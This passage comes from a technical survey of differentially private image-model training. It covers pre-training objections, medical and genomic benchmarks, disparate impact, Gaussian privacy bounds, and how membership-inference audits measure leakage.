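Tramèr and colleagues doubt that giving the public a better explanation of what the guarantee covers would be enough, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. They fear that a leak from a model labelled "private" would also damage trust in uses of differential privacy that protect everyone's records, such as the US census.

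Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model adds to the harm done when personal details first appeared online, because it spreads them much further. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers scattered but technically public facts about a person and makes them easy to find. Their argument is strongest when a developer collects new web data or keeps the pre-trained weights secret. If the weights are already public, releasing a fine-tuned version reveals nothing about the web data that an attacker could not learn from the original, though it may still put the information in front of many more people.

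Changing the pre-training data would address the problem more directly. Developers could use carefully selected sources, ask for consent, or generate images that show nobody. Images generated by random processes greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but Tramèr and colleagues report that on ImageNet at ε = 8 they raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.39%. Developers can also pre-train with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma, but they would first have to remove personal details that appear on many pages.

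The objection does not weaken the guarantee for the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patient records at ε = 1, those records get the full ε = 1 guarantee. The guarantee does not cover the pre-training data, so the hospital would be wrong to claim that the model is private for everyone whose data it was trained on.

### Who runs the model

The most accurate pre-trained models are often too large to run on a phone or laptop. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the best private ImageNet models in 2022 had over 250 million parameters and needed more than 100 billion arithmetic operations per image, while MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, has about 25 million parameters. People who want to use a large model may have to send their photographs or messages to a company's servers. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about its training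 data, but it does not stop the company from reading what users send.

A developer who needs a certain level of accuracy may therefore have to choose whom to protect. A large model fine-tuned with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but it exposes its users' inputs to the server's owner. A small model fine-tuned without differential privacy can run on each user's own device, but it may reveal the training data. Large models are also hard to fine-tune on personal devices, so the people who supply the training data may have to expose it to a server's owner too.

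This objection has become weaker as small models have improved. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged the newer interest in models that run on devices, and suggested training small models to imitate large ones on a single task. A network of 250 million parameters takes about one gigabyte of memory. The objection also matters less to a hospital or bank that can download a model and run it on its own computers, but it still applies to consumer services built on the largest models. Encrypted computation could in principle hide users' data from the server, but Tramèr and colleagues judged it several orders of magnitude too slow for models of that size.

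### How much the private data contribute

Good results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may be weak evidence of how well private fine-tuning works on sensitive data, because those datasets closely resemble the pre-training data. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes. Private fine-tuning mostly adapts it to smaller, blurrier pictures. Tramèr and colleagues find the use of JFT as public data even stranger, because JFT is available only inside Google, while anyone can download ImageNet, which serves as the private data.

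Google Research's *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification* defends ImageNet as a stand-in for private data on the grounds that the dataset is hard enough to require a large model and that other researchers can obtain it and check the results. Those are good reasons to compare training methods on ImageNet, but they do not show that a method would work on data unlike anything on the web.

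The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues is better evidence that the benefit does not depend entirely on shared classes, since Places365 contains no animal pictures and ImageNet contains many. Pre-training on Places365 still nearly doubled ImageNet accuracy under otherwise equal conditions, from 20.6% to 40.7%. But their best result was far below the 75.4% that De and colleagues got from a 50-layer network pre-trained on JFT-300M. Some of that difference comes from the larger network and much larger dataset, and some probably from the closer match between JFT-300M and ImageNet.

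Comparing with models that use no private data tests this more directly. CLIP and similar models learn to match pictures with written descriptions, so they can do zero-shot classification, which means choosing among a dataset's class names without training on that dataset. The CLIP figures below come from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model, and the newer figures come from *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024), which describes an 18-billion-parameter version.

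| Dataset | De and colleagues, ε = 8 | CLIP, zero-shot | EVA-CLIP-18B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | 86.7% | 75.3% | 83.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the private result was only half a point better than a model that had been public for a year, and the newer model beats it without using any private images. The newer model also beats the private result on CIFAR-100, by a wider margin. Neither dataset can now show that private fine-tuning is useful in absolute terms. ImageNet still can, but the margin is small. EVA-CLIP-18B matches the private network's accuracy at ε = 0.5, and Tramèr and colleagues cite another model whose zero-shot accuracy is 85.7%, one point below the private result at ε = 8.

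Mokhtari and colleagues report an even higher zero-shot accuracy for CIFAR-10, 99.75%, but this figure is probably the area under the curve (AUC). Their tables list the same number beside an accuracy of about 94.5% for privately trained classifiers. AUC measures how reliably a model scores members of a class above non-members, and it is often much higher than accuracy.

Their tables also show results with and without private training for the same starting model. A smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, classifies CIFAR-10 with 91.6% accuracy without training on it. Mokhtari and colleagues trained a small private classifier on the same model's features at ε = 3 and reached up to 94.8%. Training on the private images therefore removed more than a third of the errors. A developer could have removed even more by switching to the larger CLIP model without using the private data.

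Mokhtari and colleagues note that legal, ethical or computing constraints may rule out models trained on huge, unfiltered web collections. The other two objections also apply fully to zero-shot models of this kind, because these models learn from unchecked web data and the best of them are very large.

Private data matter most where public models do badly. EVA-CLIP-18B classifies only 83.0% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, while Abadi and colleagues reached 97% in 2016 by training on the digits at ε = 8. On PCam, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue images, EVA-CLIP-18B's accuracy is 65.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tramèr and colleagues use "Transfermania" for a world in which public data cover most sensitive tasks and "Privacyland" for one in which they do not. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires experiments on sensitive kinds of data, such as medical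 records.

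## Medical images and genomes

Public pre-training also helps with medical images, even though X-rays look nothing like the everyday photographs it uses. At ε = 8, the best private classifier of chest X-rays comes within about four points of the best non-private one, but this required a large dataset, a strong starting model and a lot of computation. The gap is far larger on smaller medical datasets. In a test on plant genes at ε = 10, accuracy was between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

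### Retinal photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues propose two medical datasets as benchmarks because people have good reason to want such images protected. One of them, EyePACS, contains photographs of the back of the eye, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. The task is to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4.

The study reports AUC instead of accuracy. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Medical researchers often prefer AUC because many datasets contain mostly healthy people. A classifier that labels everyone healthy can have high accuracy on such data, but its AUC is 50%.

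The table shows the AUC of five models on EyePACS. The handcrafted filters are the fixed filters that did well on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, and ViT-G/14 is a large open version of CLIP.

| Model | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | none | 55.45% | 56.53% | 57.65% | 61.97% |
| Handcrafted filters and a small network | none | 63.73% | 66.36% | 67.37% | 69.28% |
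| Wide-ResNet, last layer trained | ImageNet | 67.73% | 68.68% | 69.10% | 73.21% |
| ViT-G/14 features and a small network | LAION-2B (web images) | 65.47% | 70.30% | 72.30% | 73.36% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers trained | ImageNet | 69.34% | 79.21% | 80.78% | 83.61% |

Without public data, the best private model scored 67.37% at ε = 8, only 1.9 points below the same model without privacy. But the model was weak even without privacy. Its private score was 16.2 points below the best non-private model in the study and 27.7 points below the best published result, 95.1%. Pre-training and full fine-tuning raised the private score to 80.78%, which is 2.8 points below the same model without privacy and 14.3 points below the best published result.

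The comparison with the record overstates the accuracy lost to privacy. Of the 14.3-point gap, 11.5 points remain when the noise is removed, so they reflect a weaker model. The record may also be for an easier task, since it comes from a 2019 replication study by Voets and colleagues that apparently only detects whether retinopathy is present, while Mokhtari and colleagues grade five levels of severity. A hospital would still care about the absolute score, because a model that loses little accuracy to noise may be too inaccurate to use.

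Unlike on CIFAR-10, the private images are clearly necessary here. Without training on them, ViT-G/14 has an AUC of 50.73%, which is no better than guessing. The pre-trained features also need a lot of adjustment. At ε = 8, training every layer of the Wide-ResNet raised the score by 11.7 points compared with training only the last one. Most of that benefit remained at ε = 3, where the score was 1.6 points lower, but almost none remained at ε = 1.

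### Chest X-rays

The other benchmark, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients. The classifier checks each image for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and one image can show several. The last two rows of the table give published record results that Mokhtari and colleagues list for comparison.

| Model | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
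|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | none | 76.90% | 78.68% | 87.31% |
| Handcrafted filters and a small network | none | 78.16% | 79.68% | 80.65% |
| ViT-G/14 features and a small network | LAION-2B | 80.63% | 82.27% | 82.28% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers trained | ImageNet | 78.46% | 82.62% | 87.62% |
| Best published private model | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 89.2% | – |
| Best published non-private model | ImageNet | – | – | 93.7% |

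The choice of measure matters here too, because the model that lost less to privacy was also the less accurate one. At ε = 8, ViT-G/14 lost almost nothing, while the pre-trained Wide-ResNet lost five points but still scored slightly higher.

On CheXpert, pre-training added 2.9 points to the best private score at ε = 8, compared with 13.4 on EyePACS. CheXpert has over six times as many training images, so a model can learn more from the private data alone. Pre-training hardly changed the Wide-ResNet's score without privacy but added 3.9 points at ε = 8, so its main benefit on this dataset was to make up for the noise.

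The best public data also differed by dataset. At ε = 1, the features ViT-G/14 learned from web images gave the study's highest score on CheXpert, but the Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet did better on EyePACS. This comparison slightly favours the Wide-ResNet, because Mokhtari and colleagues trained all its layers and kept ViT-G/14 frozen.

### Which CIFAR-10 techniques carried over

Mokhtari and colleagues also tested the techniques that De and colleagues had developed on CIFAR-10. They added these techniques in the same order at ε = 3 and dropped any that did not help before adding the next. The table shows the results for the model with handcrafted filters. The CIFAR-10 column gives accuracy and the other two give AUC.

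| Change | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert | EyePACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.18% | 79.15% | 57.10% |
| Best form of normalisation | 68.29% | 80.99% | 66.35% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 66.47% | 81.54% | 66.24% |
| Weight standardisation | 68.96% | 82.11% | 65.81% |
| Several altered versions of each image | 69.16% | 81.41% | 65.69% |
| Averaging the weights over time | 68.07% | 82.24% | 66.65% |

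Normalisation was the only change that clearly helped on all three datasets. Larger batches improved most of the CheXpert models but few of the EyePACS ones, probably because training was fixed at 20 passes over the data, which left too few steps on the smaller EyePACS dataset. Larger batches did help the handcrafted-filter model on EyePACS when it trained for longer. Altered images generally lowered scores on EyePACS, and averaging the weights helped only occasionally.

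Pretraining on images generated by random processes, which had worked well on CIFAR-10, also gave mixed results. With a linear classifier at ε = 8, it did better than handcrafted filters on EyePACS (63.95% to 62.50%) but worse on CheXpert (77.25% to 78.30%).

Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. But in their own CIFAR-10 tests, the last four changes left accuracy slightly below the level reached with normalisation alone, whereas De and colleagues had gained more than 13 points from them. The model and the length of training had changed as well as the images, which may explain part of the failure, so the results do not show that these techniques are unsuitable for medical data.

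### How another team came much closer

Leonard Berrada, Soham De and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold the record for differentially private training on CheXpert. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, they came within a few points of the best non-private results on four datasets. The two medical datasets were CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,000 chest X-rays.

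| Dataset | Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same model, no privacy | Best published, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | AUC | 86.34% | 89.24% | 89.97% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | AUC | 76.40% | 79.53% | 81.14% | 84.04% |
| ImageNet | accuracy | 86.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Places-365 | accuracy | – | 58.2% | 60.8% | 60.7% |

On CheXpert at ε = 8, their private model scored 6.6 points higher than the best private model Mokhtari and colleagues trained. Without differential privacy, the lead was only 2.4 points, so roughly a third of the 6.6-point difference seems to come from a better model and the rest from losing less to the noise.

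Berrada and colleagues started from a much stronger model, NFNet-F0, a 72-million-weight image classifier designed to work without batch normalisation. They pre-trained it on the 14 million photographs in ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned every layer on the X-rays. The Wide-ResNet of Mokhtari and colleagues had been pre-trained on the standard ImageNet collection, which is a tenth of that size, with each photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

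They also used far more computation. Their run at ε = 8 took 3,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or about 55 passes over the data. Most of the other study's experiments used 20 passes and batches of 1,024. The run took up to 42 hours on a TPUv3, one of Google's AI processors, while ordinary fine-tuning took about one hour. Averaging the predictions of ten versions of the model saved during training may also have helped a little.

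AUC makes the remaining gap look small. The private model's AUC on CheXpert is 3.8 points below the published record, but it ranks 10.8% of pairs of sick and healthy patients in the wrong order, compared with 7.0% for the record-holding model, an increase of more than half. The official CheXpert test set has only 668 images, too few to reliably measure the 0.7-point gap between the private and non-private versions. The 1.6-point gap on MIMIC-CXR is better evidence because it comes from about 32,000 test images.

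A different training setup can do much worse on similar images. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, another collection of chest X-rays, by training a small number of added weights. At ε = 8, DP-SGD reached an AUC of 59.2% and their correlated-noise method reached 64.5%, compared with about 75% without privacy. At ε = 1 and 2, every method was close to guessing. Training so few weights may partly explain the poor results, since full fine-tuning helped so much in the other two studies.

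The CheXpert guarantees each cover a single X-ray, but the average patient in the dataset has about 3.5 images. For a patient with three, the guarantee at ε = 8 weakens to ε = 24. Berrada and colleagues' result at ε = 1 would still give that patient a guarantee of ε = 3, which makes it more useful to a hospital than the result at ε = 8.

### Smaller datasets and enormous budgets

Accuracy losses vary widely across medical data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a 2026 review, lists studies with privacy budgets of 8 to 10 in which accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.4% on chest CT scans, from 82% to 78% on tissue images and from 69% to 61% on photographs of skin. Each study has its own baseline, so the figures are a better guide to the range of outcomes than to which kind of data is hardest.

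*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) compares results on three datasets. RadImageNet is a large collection of radiology images, HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and MSD Liver consists of scans in which the model must outline the liver and any tumours. The paper uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for the first two, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. For the liver scans it uses the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

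| Task | Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | MCC | 64.95% | 68.75% | 69.99% | 70.83% | 71.83% |
| HAM10000 | MCC | 15.60% | 37.48% | 42.83% | 51.98% | 51.66% |
| MSD Liver, liver | Dice | 42.84% | 74.71% | 79.06% | 91.20% | 91.58% |
| MSD Liver, tumour | Dice | 0.96% | 3.01% | 5.55% | 29.73% | 28.38% |

At ε = 8, the model for the large dataset kept 96% of its non-private score, while the skin-lesion model kept 73%. The tumour model kept only 11%, too little to be useful. Tumours are small and varied, and the non-private model was already bad at finding them.

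Ziller and colleagues propose a much larger budget for such cases. At ε = 10⁹, models trained on the two smaller datasets showed no statistically significant loss of performance. The formal guarantee is empty at that budget, since e^ε is a number with more than 400 million digits. But the noise still stopped a practical attack, in which an attacker without access to the dataset used one of the strongest known methods for reconstructing training images. The attack recovered every image when there was no noise and none at any of the private settings, even the loosest. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

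This result is a good reason to add a little noise rather than none, because the noise barely reduces accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the data are safe, because it depends on the attacks available in 2024. The theoretical limit on reconstruction at these budgets is 100%, so a better attack is possible. Even at ε = 8, the worst-case limit ranged from 0.04% on RadImageNet to 18% on the liver scans.

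Ziller and colleagues accept that very large budgets do not protect against membership inference, but they consider the attack of little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the patient's image. In medicine, however, membership can reveal a diagnosis. If an attacker has a person's scan and learns that it was used to train a model on cancer patients, the attacker learns that the person was diagnosed with cancer.

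### Genomes and federated training

Genetic data are harder still, because each record is very long and datasets often contain few records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) used data from a 2025 challenge run by the US standards agency NIST on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of records. The organisers chose soybean genomes to avoid using human ones. The model had to use 125,767 gene variants to predict which of four colours a seed coat would be.

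Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of training among four participants, who made 1, 5 or 20 passes over their own data in each round. Without differential privacy, accuracy reached about 93%. At ε = 200, it was 83% to 85% with 1 or 5 passes and 79.8% with 20. At ε = 10, training never stabilized, and accuracy ended between 16% and 47%, depending on the number of passes.

The private models also used a different type of normalisation and a simpler optimiser, so noise does not explain the whole drop from 93%. But the models at ε = 200 had the same changes and still worked, which makes noise the likely cause of the failure at ε = 10. No tests covered values between 10 and 200, so a usable budget may exist in that range.

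Much of the difficulty comes from the small number of records. The reference sets that the challenge provided for each participant held between 23 and 95 records, and at that size the same ε requires much more noise. Bertoli also had no pre-trained model to start from, and the X-ray results depended on one.

Federated training makes the problem worse when each participant adds its own noise. Averaging the updates of four participants halves the noise, because independent noise partly cancels. If the same records were in one place, a batch four times as large would need noise only once, and dividing by the larger batch size would cut that noise to a quarter. At the same ε, the federated model therefore trains with twice as much noise. With 100 participants of equal size, it would train with ten times as much.

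The noise did stop the attacks at ε = 10. In the challenge, an attacker who controlled the central server tried to work out which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Bertoli combined the outputs of seven attack models and was right 53% of the time without differential privacy, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10. Random assignment gives about 26%. In a separate test on one participant, with at most 1% false positives, the attack still identified 4 of 13 training records at ε = 200 but none at ε = 10. The protection at ε = 10 is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had learned too little to reveal much about its training data.

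### Who loses the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD lowers accuracy much more for groups with few training examples. For instance, a model that identified gender from photographs was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap.

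Both steps of DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for small groups. A network makes more mistakes on examples it rarely sees, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. The added noise is the same size for everyone, but it obscures a small group's signal more easily because that group adds fewer gradients to the sum. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) measured a fall of 68 points for a rare class and 7 points for the common ones. However, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy in two tables of personal records. Xu, Du and Wu suggest that the effect also depends on the model and on how complex each group's data are.

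The groups with the lowest accuracy may also get the least privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example instead of one limit for all. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the least accurate class, was 44% higher than for cars, the most accurate. In a set of face photographs, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest accuracy.

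Other training methods may spread the accuracy loss more evenly. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports smaller disparities with PATE, in which many models train on separate parts of the data and then label new examples by a noisy vote. Some researchers have changed DP-SGD to use a different clipping norm for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group.

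Berrada and colleagues dispute that private training must increase inequality. They divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex, race and type of insurance, and measured how far each group's AUC fell below the overall AUC. Averaged over 20 runs, the gaps at ε = 8 were about the same as without privacy, even for small groups. With privacy, the largest gaps by race and sex were somewhat larger, while those by age and insurance were smaller.

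They suspect that earlier studies found greater inequality because their private models were much less accurate overall. To test this, they trained a private CIFAR-10 model to about 81% accuracy and stopped a non-private one early, at about 80%. The worst class did equally badly in both, which suggests that noise does not harm some classes more than others when all are equally common. In practice, however, nobody would deploy a model deliberately stopped early. Private training did widen the gaps between classes compared with the fully trained non-private model, which reached 93%.

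The same study found that private training can fail on rare classes. With 90% of the cat pictures removed, leaving about 500, the private model at ε = 8 still reached about 75% accuracy overall but never labelled an image as a cat. With cars, an easier class, private training did no extra harm when a quarter or half of the pictures remained, but it did when only a tenth were left. A hospital with a few hundred cases of a rare disease could therefore train a model that has good overall accuracy but never diagnoses the disease.

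## What protection epsilon 8 to 10 gives against attacks

For any training procedure with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formal guarantee limits an attacker to being right at most 99.97% of the time about whether a given example was in the training set. Because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the limit for a model trained with it at those values is lower, about 80%. In tests, attackers who see only the finished model usually do much worse than 80%, but exceptions include one popular way of fine-tuning a public model.

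### Converting epsilon into attack success

Suppose a coin flip decides whether an example goes into the training set, and an attacker who sees the result has to guess which way the coin fell. The attacker can wrongly flag an outsider, at the false positive rate (FPR), or miss a member, at the false negative rate (FNR). Applying the definition of differential privacy in both directions gives

$$e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta .$$

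Adding the two inequalities gives a minimum for the total error, and so a maximum for the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}}{2}\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This bound is 99.97% at ε = 8 and 99.995% at ε = 10. Some procedures do leak this much. In randomised response, the coin-flipping survey technique, a respondent at ε = 8 would answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 99.97% of the time.

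DP-SGD leaks less than that. It behaves much like a Gaussian mechanism, which publishes a number with Gaussian noise added. If one example shifts the number by μ standard deviations of the noise, the attacker has to tell a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on μ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, list the μ that matches common values of ε and δ. It comes from solving

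$$\delta=\Phi(\mu/2-t)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\bigl[1-\Phi(t+\mu/2)\bigr],\qquad t=\varepsilon/\mu,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is 1.67 for ε = 8 and 2.00 for ε = 10. The limits on the attacker are then

$$\text{accuracy}\le\Phi(\mu/2),\qquad \mathrm{TPR}\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})+\mu\right).$$

The table compares these limits with those from the bare guarantee.

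| Limit on the attacker | ε = 8, bare guarantee | ε = 8, Gaussian | ε = 10, bare guarantee | ε = 10, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced guess | 99.97% | 79.8% | over 99.99% | 84.1% |
| Members detected at 10% FPR | 99.97% | 65.1% | over 99.99% | 76.4% |
| Members detected at 1% FPR | 99.97% | 25.6% | over 99.99% | 37.2% |
| Members detected at 0.1% FPR | 99.97% | 7.8% | over 99.99% | 13.8% |
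| Members detected at 0.01% FPR | 29.8% | 2.0% | over 99.99% | 4.3% |

The bottom row is the example of the patient's scan from the first section, where a telltale outcome would occur in one training run out of 10,000 without the scan. The ε = 8 guarantee alone allows that probability to rise to 30%. With Gaussian noise, it can rise to at most 2%, which is still 200 times the starting value.

The rows with low false positive rates matter most to an attacker who wants to accuse or expose a particular person. If half the candidates are members, 96% of the people the attacker flags at ε = 8 and a 1% false positive rate are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the share drops to about one in five. The Gaussian limit therefore gives real protection when few of the candidates are members, but much less when the attacker already has good reason to suspect someone.

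The Gaussian curve describes DP-SGD very closely in the cases that Gomez and colleagues tested. They recomputed the guarantee for De and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, which reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, and found μ = 1.57. A table in the same paper lists 1.3 for this model, but the run's settings support 1.57, and multiplying the signal-to-noise ratio r of Sander and colleagues by √2 gives 1.56. With μ = 1.57 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a modern accountant gives an ε of about 7.5, slightly better than the published 8. At a 10% false positive rate, an attacker can detect at most 61% of members, whereas the bound from ε and δ alone is 99.95%.

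Gomez and colleagues always choose μ large enough that the Gaussian curve overstates the attacker's success, so their limits hold even where the curve fits poorly. As a rule of thumb, the curve overstates the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR by at most two percentage points when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. The large-batch runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet meet both conditions. The rule also assumes that every batch is freshly drawn at random, but many programs do not draw batches this way.

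### What audits measure

The Gaussian limits apply to an attacker with extraordinary powers, who knows every other training example, sees every intermediate version of the weights and chooses which example to attack. A privacy audit tests how well attackers do with these powers or with fewer. The auditor plants a conspicuous example called a canary, such as a blank or mislabelled image, trains with and without it, and records how often an attack can tell the difference. The error rates then give a lower bound on μ,

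$$\mu\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\overline{\mathrm{FPR}})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{\mathrm{FNR}}),$$

where the bars mark upper confidence limits on the measured rates. Converting μ back gives a measured epsilon. The true value is probably at least that high, and a better attack could show that it is higher.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited a CIFAR-10 model with 79% accuracy at a stated ε of 8. When the attacker saw every update and could insert gradients directly, the measured epsilon was 7.09. At stated budgets of 1, 4 and 16, it was 0.95, 3.73 and 13.95. The method needed only two training runs because every training step supplied an observation. A 2021 audit that gave the attacker the same powers on the same dataset had measured less than 1 at a stated ε of 8. Most of the increase came from better statistics, not from changes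 in how models are trained, so a low measured epsilon may only mean that the audit was too weak to detect the leakage.

Few outsiders have these powers, but participants in federated learning can see successive versions of the shared model. Nasr and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who watches training but can insert only images. For a Wide-ResNet with a stated epsilon below 10, the measured epsilon stayed close to the stated one. Most of the leakage occurred early, and the measured epsilon was higher for the first 250 of 2,500 steps than for the whole run.

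The result was very different when the attacker saw only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it at ε = 8, and measured an epsilon of about 1.6 for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. At that value, an attacker guesses membership with about 58% accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely, and detects about 3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Other networks and datasets gave lower values, and a dataset of random pixels gave no measured epsilon above zero. The noise stops this attacker. When they removed it but kept the clipping, the measured epsilon was between 23 and 41, and the most the experiment could measure was 44.

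An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker controls the initial weights. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the attacker choose them. The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers this case, which can arise in practice when a developer downloads a pre-trained model from an untrustworthy source. They first trained the network on similar data until ordinary images produced only small gradients, so the canary's gradient stood out.

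| Stated ε = 10, attacker sees only the final model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting weights | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Starting weights chosen by the attacker | 6.48 | 4.96 |

These networks were small and reached only 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each training step used the whole dataset, so the attacker had no uncertainty about which examples were in a batch. It is unclear whether this kind of attack would work as well on a large network trained on random batches.

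In another experiment, Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer of a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet. The paper gives two sets of figures, but the measured epsilon is at least 7.69 in both, against a formal limit of 10. The attacker reached this level without the training history, even when the last layer started from ordinary weights, probably because so simple a model does little to mask the effect of a carefully designed canary. The result matters because last-layer training is popular, accurate and takes little compute. A typical photograph would probably leak much less than the canary, but a developer who trains only the last layer should not count on much protection beyond the formal limit for an unusual record.

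### A selection error in published audits

Several of these measured values are too high for the confidence claimed for them. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors choose the threshold above which an attack's score counts as a guess that an example was in the training data. Many auditors try every threshold and report the highest epsilon, but calculate the confidence interval as though they had fixed the threshold in advance. The highest result is partly due to chance, so the reported lower bound exceeds the true epsilon more often than the stated confidence level allows.

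Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 2, equivalent to ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A 95% confidence lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the method picked the best threshold using 10,000 observations for each case, its bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits. Collecting more observations made the problem worse. A regulator using this method could wrongly accuse about one in five compliant companies of breaking their privacy promises.

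They then repeated earlier experiments and calculated the bounds in several valid ways, such as choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring on the rest. The last column below shows the highest valid result for each experiment.

| Audit | Stated ε | Measured ε, original method | Measured ε, valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees every update and inserts gradients | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
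| Attacker inserts gradients, sees only the final weights | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Single training run, newer analysis | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Single training run, older analysis | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning, final model only | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Small network on pictures of clothes, final model only | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The original method in the bottom row was already valid, and a more efficient one raised the result slightly. The top row repeats the protocol of Nasr and colleagues, whose audit seemed to show that the proof for DP-SGD is almost exact. The valid bound supports a weaker claim because it accounts for only two-thirds of the stated budget. However, some of the drop comes from the correction itself, because the valid methods are conservative. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in less than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The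 warning about last-layer fine-tuning still stands, since even with a valid method, an attacker who sees only the final model can demonstrate four-fifths of the stated budget.

Auditing a large model hundreds of times is too expensive for most developers, so methods that need only one training run are attractive. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes one that recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit when the auditor can watch training. The method also detects programming mistakes, such as noise scaled to half the clipping norm actually used, that can leave a model with far less privacy than claimed.

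An algorithm can also lower its measured epsilon without changing the proven one. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) periodically remove the training examples with the largest gradients or the most surprising labels, and prove that this uses no extra privacy budget. The measured epsilon fell to almost zero in a wide range of audits that plant an image and inspect the final model, with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered models leak less or existing audits are good only at detecting the kind of unusual example that the filter removes. Until someone finds out which is right, a measured epsilon near zero is weak evidence of safety.

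### Reconstructing training data

The Gaussian limit also applies to attackers who try to recover a record or one of its fields. Gomez and colleagues explain that replacing the false positive rate in the TPR formula with the attacker's chance of success without the model gives the highest possible chance with it. An attacker who could guess a record correctly once in a million tries without the model would succeed at most 0.1% of the time with it at ε = 8, and 0.3% at ε = 10. For a yes-or-no field that the attacker would guess correctly half the time without the model, the limits are 95% and 98%.

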